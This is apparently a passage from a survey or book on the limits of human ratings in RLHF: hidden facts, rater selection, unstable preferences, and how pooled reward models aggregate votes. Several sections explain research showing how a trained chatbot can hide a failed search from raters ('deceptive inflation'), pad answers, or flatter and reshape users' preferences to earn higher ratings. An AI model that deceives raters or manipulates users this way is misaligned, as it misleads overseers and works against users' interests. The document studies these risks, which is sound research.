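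### Facts the rater cannot check

Knowing that the woman has high blood pressure won't help a rater who can't tell whether the warning is correct. Judging an answer is even harder when the AI system searches the internet or uses other software, because the rater may see only the final answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system when raters can't see everything it did.

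They assume that raters guess what happened from what they can see, then choose the option with the higher expected value. If o and o′ are the visible parts of two attempts, the usual formula becomes

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here G is the true value of everything the system did, E[G | o] is the rater's estimate of that value after seeing o, and β is the rater's reliability, as before. A developer who ignores the difference between the estimate and the true value will train the system to look good to the rater.

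Suppose the chatbot can look up whether coffee interferes with the father's tablets. If the search succeeds, a short, confident answer is worth 10 to the user. The same answer with a long, tedious record of the search is worth 7. If the search fails, admitting this is worth 4, since the user can then ask a pharmacist, while a confident guess is worth 0. The rater can't tell the guess from the short answer that follows a successful search.

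If the rater thinks that 80 per cent of short, confident answers follow successful searches, they will value each one at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. After a failed search, a guess therefore scores 8 and an honest admission scores 4, so training teaches the chatbot to hide the failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system scores better by making raters overestimate its work.

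A more suspicious rater might put the figure at 30 per cent, so that each confident answer looks worth 3. The rater now prefers the admission to the guess, but after a successful search also rates the long record at 7 and the short answer at only 3. The chatbot therefore learns to pad its answers with proof that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for correcting a rater's underestimate in a way that leaves the user worse off. No level of trust prevents both guessing and padding here, because the rater would have to value the same confident answer at 4 or less and at 7 or more.

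Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the same events always look the same to the rater, and training finds a behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't. Compared with a truly best behaviour that training would have rejected, the behaviour it finds must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs, but might still not learn what the raters value. Suppose a rater thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a short, confident answer was checked, and their choices show only that they give it an expected value of 8. That fits a rater who values a checked answer at 10 and a guess at 0, but it also fits one who values a checked answer at 5 and a guess at 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. The developer couldn't distinguish these two raters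 from such choices alone, even with infinitely many of them. Lang and colleagues describe exactly when this ambiguity remains and when other comparisons remove it.

The researchers also ran four simple simulations in which an AI agent installed software and a simulated rater read its log. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs would be much harder to specify, and nobody knows everything a complex system might have done.

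Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, allowing up to 30 minutes for each claim, far longer than most raters would spend. Of the 12 replies they identified as making factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Two errors concerned health: one reply understated deaths from pregnancy in the United States, and another misattributed a recommendation about sugar.

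Twelve replies from 2023 models are too few to estimate how often users reward errors, and today's models may make fewer errors. But the cases do show that a rating depends heavily on the rater's knowledge. One user knew enough about Italian comics to catch the model inventing things. Another dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Adding raters who also lack the relevant knowledge would repeat the second user's mistake, but a pharmacist with access to the search record could correct it.

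### Changing who rates and how

Developers can also choose different raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this choice and compared it with the effects of changing the rating scale and how disagreement is handled. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge five answers each to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. People disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers.

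Ali and colleagues estimated that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. They also estimated that conservatives rated the answers 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. They then used DPO to train copies of seven language models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for each group. The copies trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

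In each case, the higher-scoring model was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored all the final outputs by the same standard, so a higher score doesn't mean that the group's members have better values or that the model served them better. The published comparison doesn't show, for example, whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings.

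The technical choices mattered more than the raters' demographic group. Training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 points for a two-way choice. The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect:

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
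| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Used one rater's judgment | 14.6 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | 3.9 |

Some of these differences may come from the amount of data, since people disagreed about most answers and keeping only the unanimous ones discards most of the dataset. But averaging and majority voting both leave one label per answer, and averaging did 7 points better, so information about how much people disagreed probably helped. There was little difference between averaging and keeping every rating, which weakens the claim that developers must preserve each individual judgment.

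People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. So a developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women will still miss much of why people's ratings differ. For the coffee question, a sample balanced by sex and politics might include hardly anyone who takes heart tablets.

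### What raters are there to do

Whether a sample of raters is good depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may give *evidence* about facts or public opinion. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

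Each role calls for different raters and different questions. For an answer about coffee, they might look like this:

| Role | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Does this follow our policy on health advice? | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this accurate? | Usually one verdict |
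| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know public opinion well | Would most people find this warning patronising? | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the system be allowed to give this answer? | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

High agreement between raters is a good sign if they are extending the developers' judgment or reporting facts. It is the wrong test if they are representing the public's opinions or exercising its authority, because a representative group should disagree when the public does.

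Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic's early work as a case of evidence, because its instructions were looser. Developers can't mix conflicting roles, for example by selecting raters who agree with them and then claiming that those raters speak for the public. Vague instructions also cause problems. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and might have applied company policy, their own standards or the community's.

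Coyne recommends having different people judge different qualities. Pharmacists could check the claims about coffee and tablets, and a representative sample could judge the tone. This seems better than asking one rater for an overall verdict, though someone must still decide how to weigh tone against accuracy.

### People who never use the system

The father's standing depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the developers' judgment, his interests count only as far as the developers care about them. If raters give evidence, he may know things they don't, such as how hard it would be for him to change his breakfast. If raters have authority, he could be on the panel, but only if the developer draws it from the general public rather than its customers.

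Ordinary end users do consider other people. In PRISM, 21 per cent of participants asked for the model to keep people safe, and some of them mentioned harm to others. The woman presumably cares about her father, but her thumbs up records whether the answer satisfied her, and she may not know what he would accept or how the advice affected him.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, doubt that hiring a wider range of raters would fix this. They draw on earlier research into annotation work to argue that raters under pressure to meet quality targets tend to put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views. A retired heart patient who rates answers for money may therefore judge them as he expects the company would.

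They also distinguish asking people from giving them power. About 1,000 Americans took part in Collective Constitutional AI, but Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, even though it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. Coyne thinks the method probably mixes the authority and evidence roles. But if the company can set aside most of what the public chose, any authority the participants have is limited.

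Peter and Devlin want alignment to start from a particular use and the people it affects. Their argument shows why high satisfaction among a model's users can't establish that it treats other people well. This is especially clear in one of their two cases, a chatbot that advises voters, because everyone has to live under the government that its users help elect. The argument rests on political theory and examples, so it doesn't show how much worse current models treat people who never use them.

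### Can prompts, memory and personalisation supply the context?

Defenders of ratings can reasonably reply that a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and the prompt can include the user's circumstances. The woman can mention her blood pressure, or the chatbot can ask about it or remember it from an earlier conversation. The ratings then only need to train the chatbot in the general skill of using whatever the prompt contains. Among PRISM participants, 12 per cent asked for some form of customisation and only 1 per cent rejected it.

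Developers can also learn an individual's standards directly. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system in which a person comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features the person cares about and suggests others they might have overlooked. The person responds, and the model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on their behalf.

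In one study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent gathering apples in a simple grid world where other agents owned some of the orchards. In another, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked the system's predictions against those labels. The system was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version that collected explanations without the reflective conversation. The result suggests that asking people for their reasons can recover standards that labels alone miss, although all 30 participants came from one university and the tasks were far simpler than medical advice.

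A model may not use information well even when it is in the prompt. When Malaviya and colleagues added details about users to GPT-4o's prompts, an AI judge found that the model adapted better to some details than to others and had particular trouble with length, level of detail, gender and age group. Newer models may do better.

A user also can't supply what they don't know. The woman may have undiagnosed high blood pressure, or may not realise that it matters when drinking coffee. The chatbot could ask, but if raters prefer an immediate answer to a question, training will discourage it from asking. Memory doesn't solve the problem of unchecked facts either. A chatbot that knows everything about her can still hide a failed search, and its memory of her may make her trust it more.

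Personalisation helps least with other people's interests. A profile of the woman records her tastes and reactions, and training a chatbot to satisfy her more closely could make it give less weight to her father's interests. She could describe them in the prompt, but he would have no chance to correct her account.

### A test with real readers and their relatives

Researchers could measure how much these omissions matter by using health questions whose right answer depends on the reader. They would write two answers to each question and randomly assign raters to see the question alone, the question with the reader's circumstances, or the question with those circumstances and a pharmacist's check of the facts. Each pair of answers would appear once for a reader with high blood pressure and once for a reader without it, so that reversals in raters' preferences couldn't cancel out. Another group,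 people like the father, would rate answers to questions that relatives had asked about them.

The researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings and give every copy the same details about new users. Clinicians who didn't know which copy had written an answer would judge whether it was safe for the user. Relatives who had played no part in the training would say whether they accepted the advice about them.

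If the copy trained on bare questions gave equally safe advice once it had the user's details, the defenders would be right that developers can leave circumstances out of the ratings and supply them later. If only the copy trained on checked facts was safer, developers should pay for expert raters before they pay for personalisation. If relatives accepted the advice more often when people like them had done the rating, even though every copy had the same details, information about users could not replace asking the other people the advice affects.

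## Whether preferences stay the same over time

Suppose Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The assistant can't honour both requests. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change.

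The right response depends partly on why she changed her mind. There are at least four possibilities, and each would leave a different trace if the developer asked her for ratings repeatedly:

| Explanation | In Alice's case | What repeated ratings would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | She is tired tonight and will want salad again tomorrow | Answers that go back and forth with no trend |
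| Learning what she thinks | After a month of salads, she finds that she minds the diet more than she expected | Answers that settle down with experience |
| Lasting change | She has come to care more about evenings out with friends than about living longer | Old answers that predict new ones less and less well |
| Change caused by the system | The assistant has spent weeks telling her not to worry | A shift among its users that similar people without it don't show |

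If people's answers change over time, a developer should average them when the variation is random, give later answers more weight when people are learning, and collect new ratings when their preferences have changed for good. If the system caused the change, new ratings may only reflect its influence. A single round of ratings isn't enough to tell which of these four explanations applies, because all of them are compatible with the same first answer.

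Asking people to choose can also change what they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. A rater who gives the same answer twice may therefore have formed the preference by giving the first answer.

### The same kidney patients, again and again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger study, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order to make the pairs harder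 to recognise. The researchers analysed 52 people in this study and 19 in the smaller one.

People in the larger study picked their usual patient at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs, but went against their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three pairs that divided participants most. Of the 52 participants, 47 went against their usual choice at least once.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people's answers changed. On one hard pair of patients, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They also changed their answers more often when they seemed to give the two patients similar priority, as random utility theory predicts. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such people may be indifferent between the two patients, in which case their way of deciding hasn't changed.

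The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed 73 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person came from the method. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89 per cent of the time, because 60 choices are too few to identify the rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 89 and 80 per cent as evidence that people changed how they decided, but it could equally come from wavering, which the simulation left out.

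Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again contained 60 choices, including six repeated pairs that appeared twice. The patients now had eight features, including past violent crimes, drinking habits and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

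Participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual choice about 34 per cent of the time on average over six showings, the number in three sessions, and about 38 per cent over ten. These figures are below 50 per cent because whichever patient happened to win more often counts as the usual choice. On the hardest pairs, then, people departed from their usual choice more than half as often as they would have by chance.

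If people waver independently of one another, their changes of mind largely average out when a developer only wants to know what share of people favour each patient. But a developer who wants a system to decide as one particular doctor would can't cancel out that doctor's wavering by averaging over other people.

### Wavering or changing?

Keswani and colleagues next trained small neural networks, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict each person's choices. They split the participants in half twice, once by how often each person changed answers to repeated pairs and once by how much the models of that person's different sessions disagreed. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were in the less stable half both times than for the 147 who were in the more stable half both times.

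Noise alone could produce that gap. Suppose two people have priorities that never change, but one acts on them 95 per cent of the time and the other 79 per cent. A perfect model of their priorities would wrongly predict the first person's choices 5 per cent of the time and the second person's 21 per cent, a gap of 16 percentage points.

Prediction error that grows with time since training is a better sign that preferences are changing. A model trained on someone's first session should predict their second and fifth sessions equally well if they only waver, but should do worse on the fifth if their priorities are shifting. Keswani and colleagues tested this by training a network on one session and tracking its errors on later ones. In the least stable group, errors increased significantly when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the increase fell just short of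 significance when it was trained on the second.

The increase was small, however. Their published regression for networks trained on the first session implies the following error rates (assuming natural logarithms):

| Group | 10th question after training | 240th question after training |
|---|---|---|
| Most stable | 15% | 17% |
| Least stable | 27% | 31% |

The gap between the groups was already 12 points soon after training and grew by only about 2 more, so most of it can't be due to later changes. The least stable people were harder to predict from the beginning, whether because they wavered more or because they weighed more features than a model could learn from 60 choices.

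Even the small increase in error may not mean that people's preferences changed. They may have become bored and answered more erratically in later sessions, and only 132 of them completed all five. Researchers could check for boredom by predicting the same final session from networks trained on different earlier ones. The network trained on the most recent session would do best if people's preferences had changed, whereas every network would do badly if people had only become more erratic. The way people were grouped also makes growing error more likely in the least stable group, since people were placed there partly because models of their sessions differed.

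Across all participants, models of two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, but wavering at a constant rate wouldn't produce it. Some people's priorities therefore probably shifted within two weeks, though the shifts were small compared with the wavering.

The steadier participants also came to rely more on the one feature they considered most important. They may have been learning what they thought, in which case a developer should trust their later answers, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, which would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle the matter and that researchers need to ask people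 for their reasons. But reasons may not settle it either, since the most consistent participants named more features as important than their choices seemed to reflect.

Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients over a period of days, but the changes that would matter most for a model in long-term use may take years. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to care more about emotionally meaningful relationships as they age, and that generations differ in their values according to how secure they were when young. We can learn little about such changes from answers that stay stable over two weeks.

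### Asking again after people have used the answer

People can also revise a rating after they follow the advice and see what happens. A travel plan may look excellent until the hotel turns out to be full. The traveller's values haven't changed, but the first rating no longer reflects what they think of the plan.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting a second rating after a related event. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens. BITE checks for a later email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip. When one arrives, it shows the user the old conversation and asks for new ratings. It stores browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission before sharing the part between the two ratings.

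Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell 32 times and rose eight times. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. Relevance ratings changed most often, falling 36 times and rising 18 times.

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The sample is tiny, and 69 per cent of the conversations were about homework. An email doesn't show that a user acted on the advice. The study had no comparison in which users gave a second rating after the same delay but without a related event, so some of the fall could come from being asked twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more critical of the chatbot's tendency to be affirming.

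The interviews give a clearer reason to ask people for their ratings again later. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when she told colleagues, with complete confidence, about a workplace policy. She lowered her rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. She could not have discovered this by reflecting harder when she gave her first rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't assume the later rating is correct, and they acknowledge that hindsight could distort it. Good advice can still lead to a bad outcome. But when people act on advice, a developer who collects only immediate ratings will miss some of the most useful evidence about whether it helped.

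### What weeks of conversation do to people

To find out whether an AI system changes its users, researchers need to compare them with people who used a different system or none. Following users over time isn't enough, since they might have changed anyway.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also varied whether the conversations were emotional or political and whether the model remembered earlier ones. About 89 per cent of participants completed the study. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups can be attributed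 to the chatbot rather than to the kind of person who seeks out an affectionate one.

Researchers can also use repeated sessions to separate liking from wanting, which psychologists distinguish because people can crave something they no longer much enjoy. A user might rate each conversation a little lower than the last and still feel a growing urge to come back. Immediate ratings would capture the falling enjoyment and counts of daily users the growing urge, but neither measure would show which the person would endorse on reflection.

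*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. Beliefs aren't values, but a change in beliefs can alter how someone rates an answer. Many people would welcome a reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so a developer can't treat all influence as harmful.

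### How a system can gain by changing people

No one has to intend this sort of influence for training to encourage it. Carroll and colleagues show why with a model in which the person's standards can change along with the rest of the world. At each step t, the world is in some state sₜ and the person is in a "cognitive state" θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action aₜ, which can change both. The person in state θₜ gives the action a reward R, and the system tries to maximise the expected total:

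R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …

An ordinary reward model has no variable θ for a person's current preferences, so it scores an action the same way even after those preferences change. When a model includes θ, the same action can earn different rewards from the same person at different times, and the AI system can affect which reward it gets.

Suppose that Alice's assistant has two weeks to work with. Each week it can encourage her to eat well, soothe her worries and order fast food, or do nothing. If it soothes her in the first week, she stops worrying and judges everything differently in the second. Otherwise she stays as she was. These are her (invented) ratings:

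| | Encourage | Soothe | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice while she is worried | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Alice after soothing | 2 | 10 | 5 |

If the assistant encourages her in both weeks, her ratings total 6 + 6 = 12. If it soothes her in both, they total 3 + 10 = 13. Soothing gets the higher total, even though she dislikes it in the first week, because it makes her easier to please in the second. Her ratings are all sincere and she ends up satisfied, but by her original standards soothing is worth only 3 + 3 = 6.

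A system that optimized only for the current week would encourage her, since 6 is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a single irreversible change is possible, influence always yields more reward over a long enough period if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. But making a system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it, while a more far-sighted one may not.

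Carroll and colleagues compare several existing training methods to versions of this problem. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the assistant that adds up Alice's ratings as she gives them. In RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may have changed the rater's idea of a good answer. Persuasion, including sycophantic flattery, can therefore earn a higher rating. These comparisons rely on simplifications, and a model trained on single replies has little opportunity to learn how to persuade someone over several weeks. The risk should be greater if developers train on long conversations or on whether users return. The examples prove that such incentives can exist, but not how strong they are in any real product.

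### Which Alice should count?

It might seem that the assistant should just use the right version of Alice's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either permits objectionable influence or leaves the system able to do very little. The main candidates work out like this in the two-week example:

| Whose standards count | What the assistant does | Objection |
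|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | Encourages her | It would hold her to the diet even if she later had good reason to give it up |
| Alice at each moment | Soothes her | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Alice at the end | Soothes her | It ignores her earlier objections, so any influence she ends up accepting is allowed |
| Alice as she would have become without the assistant | Encourages her, if she would have stayed worried | It rules out improvements that only the assistant could have brought about, and nobody can observe this Alice |
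| Alice after careful, informed reflection | Depends on what she would conclude | Someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection |
| Every Alice who could result, none of whom may be worse off than with no assistant | Does nothing | It often forbids everything useful |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last standard themselves. Worried Alice rates two weeks of nothing at 10 and two weeks of soothing at 6, so she vetoes soothing. Soothed Alice rates two weeks of encouragement at 4, so she vetoes that. Switching between soothing and encouragement doesn't help, because worried Alice rates one week of each, in either order, at 9, still below her rating for nothing.

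Sticking to people's earlier preferences doesn't prevent influence either, though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. Regular retraining doesn't fully solve the opposite problem, in which a system entrenches a preference it helped create. Once Alice has stopped worrying, she will say in a new survey that she wants to be soothed.

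A compromise is to count several selves at once. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should reflect a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. If worried and soothed Alice had equal weight, encouraging her would score (12 + 4)/2 = 8 and soothing her (6 + 20)/2 = 13. Worried Alice would need more than about 73 per cent of the weight for encouragement to score higher. We can't get the weights from the ratings, and the assistant helps determine which future self Alice will have.

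The story behind the numbers also affects which answer seems right. Suppose the same numbers represented a child who dislikes a piano teacher's first lessons and later loves the piano. Many people would side with the later self, though the mathematics is identical. Carroll and colleagues infer that the structure of the rewards may not be enough to identify the correct standard. A developer who knew every rating Alice would give in every state of mind would still have to judge which kinds of influence were legitimate.

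In their original example, however, Alice also asked the assistant to refuse her future requests, which is a preference about which of her later preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly. A rating of a meal plan can't express them either. People have a right to change their minds about promises to themselves, so Alice's request doesn't settle what the assistant should do, but it is a reason for the assistant to ask why she has changed her mind before it orders the burger. Carroll and colleagues think acceptable assistance may be possible without a general theory, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

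### Governing change

Kanwal and Tran want developers to treat preference change as an alignment target in its own right. They divide preferences into four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. A system can satisfy immediate wants while weakening the other layers. Under their proposal, developers would limit manipulation and regulate a system's influence so that people's values develop coherently, rest on accurate beliefs, and are ones people endorse on reflection. The system should also leave people more able to act for themselves.

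This would count against an assistant that soothed Alice with false reassurance about her health, however much she liked it afterwards. But the criteria can conflict, and an assistant can influence some of the same criteria that are supposed to limit its influence. Alice may sincerely endorse her new outlook because the assistant talked her into it. Coherence is also a doubtful test, since someone who abandons a lifelong prejudice has less coherent values for a while.

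Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, look at what could happen to a whole society. In their mathematical model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values. The assistant updates the estimate at a rate λ and pulls the user towards it with strength α. Meanwhile the social conditions to which people's values must adapt keep moving, and people learn from experience at a rate w. If conditions drift steadily, and everyone holds the same values and makes no random changes, the equations imply that people lag behind by

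(1 + α/λ)/w steps.

With w = 0.1 and no influence from the assistant, people are 10 steps behind. If the assistant's influence α and its update rate λ are both 0.1, they are 20 steps behind. If the assistant updates more slowly, with λ = 0.02, the lag grows to 60 steps. An assistant that faithfully serves its user's past preferences can therefore slow the user's adjustment to new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and argue for assistants that adapt.

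The model can also produce "trust traps". People use an assistant more when its estimate matches their own values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. A user and an assistant can therefore keep agreeing even as the values and the estimate both stop fitting those circumstances, and high approval would not reveal the mismatch.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data about people. One assumption is that each set of social conditions has a best set of values, although Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty. Another is that an assistant can pull users only towards their own past values, which rules out an assistant that makes people easier to please. That omission affects the case for adaptation, because an assistant that updates quickly avoids lock-in by accepting whatever its user now prefers. It would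 let Alice drop a diet she had outgrown, but it would just as readily accept a change that its own reassurance had caused.

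## What a pooled reward model optimises

Even if everyone who rates a chatbot's answers had stable, well-informed preferences, a developer who trains one reward model on all their ratings would still have to combine those preferences into a single score for each answer. Most developers do this by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pooled comparisons, which commits them to a rule for combining preferences that they didn't choose.

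Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that that rule is Borda count, meaning that the fitted scores rank answers by their average share of wins. This holds whatever the *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who the rater is, the criterion they applied, facts only they knew, and passing moods that make them waver.

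### From best fit to Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Assume that raters compare every pair equally often, and that there are enough comparisons to know p(a, c), the share of raters who choose answer a over answer c. Assume also that the reward model can give each answer any score it likes, independently of the rest. Training then minimises

L = −Σ p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)),

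where the sum covers every pair in both orders. At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all of a's rivals. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The best fit therefore gets every answer's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

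To show that the ranking follows, we can add a comparison of a with itself to the left side, which contributes σ(0) = ½ for every answer. The left side is then the same increasing function for every answer, evaluated at that answer's own score. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

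Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40 per cent rank B over C over A. A beats each rival 60 to 40, so it gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins. B gets 0.4 against A and 1 against C, because everyone prefers B to C, for a total of 1.4. C gets 0.4. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
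| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores get A's total right by underestimating its support against B and overestimating its support against C. If the developer trains a language model hard on these scores, the model will give answer B, although most raters preferred A.

That may be a good result, since nobody puts B last, whereas 40 per cent of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad support over answers that a narrow majority likes best. Critics of the rule say it rewards bland answers.

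The comparisons can't establish whether A or B has the higher average value. Suppose the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, and the 60% majority values A at 1 and C at 0. If the majority values B at 0.9, B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6, so the Borda count picks the better answer. If the majority values B at only 0.1, every rater still makes the same choices, but B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better.

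### Where the assumptions fail

Developers usually draw answers from a language model, which produces some kinds of answer more than others, so they compare some pairs more often than others. The Borda count measures how often an answer beats a rival drawn in the same way. In the example, A ranks first if C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, and B ranks first if C makes up more. B always beats C, so its Borda count rises as C is drawn more often, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

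In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO has the same weakness, even with unlimited data. They also tried the calculation on a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They used the four possible replies as stand-ins for AI outputs and estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the Borda count ranked the third reply first, though no group liked it best. A modest change in the sampling put a different reply first.

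Language models make this problem worse by writing the same answer in many different words. If a model produces ten paraphrases of C, raters will see C far more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers then don't have to delete duplicates by hand, but they must decide what makes two answers close. A measure based on wording might treat "take the tablet" and "don't take the tablet" as near-copies.

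Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. In the example, A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the ranking becomes A, B, C. Ranking by number of wins is a different voting rule, called Copeland's rule, so this preprocessing step can change which answer comes first.

A real reward model also can't set each score independently, because it uses the same parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues explain a theorem, which several of them helped to prove, about reward models that score an answer by adding up fixed features. The theorem shows that the best-fitting model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because getting that pair right would make the fit worse elsewhere. Every standard voting rule avoids this mistake. The theorem doesn't show how common the mistake is.

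A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot match some patterns of pooled preferences. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, a Bradley–Terry reward model would have to score A higher than B by ln 2 (about 0.69), B higher than C by the same amount, and C higher than A by the same amount, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

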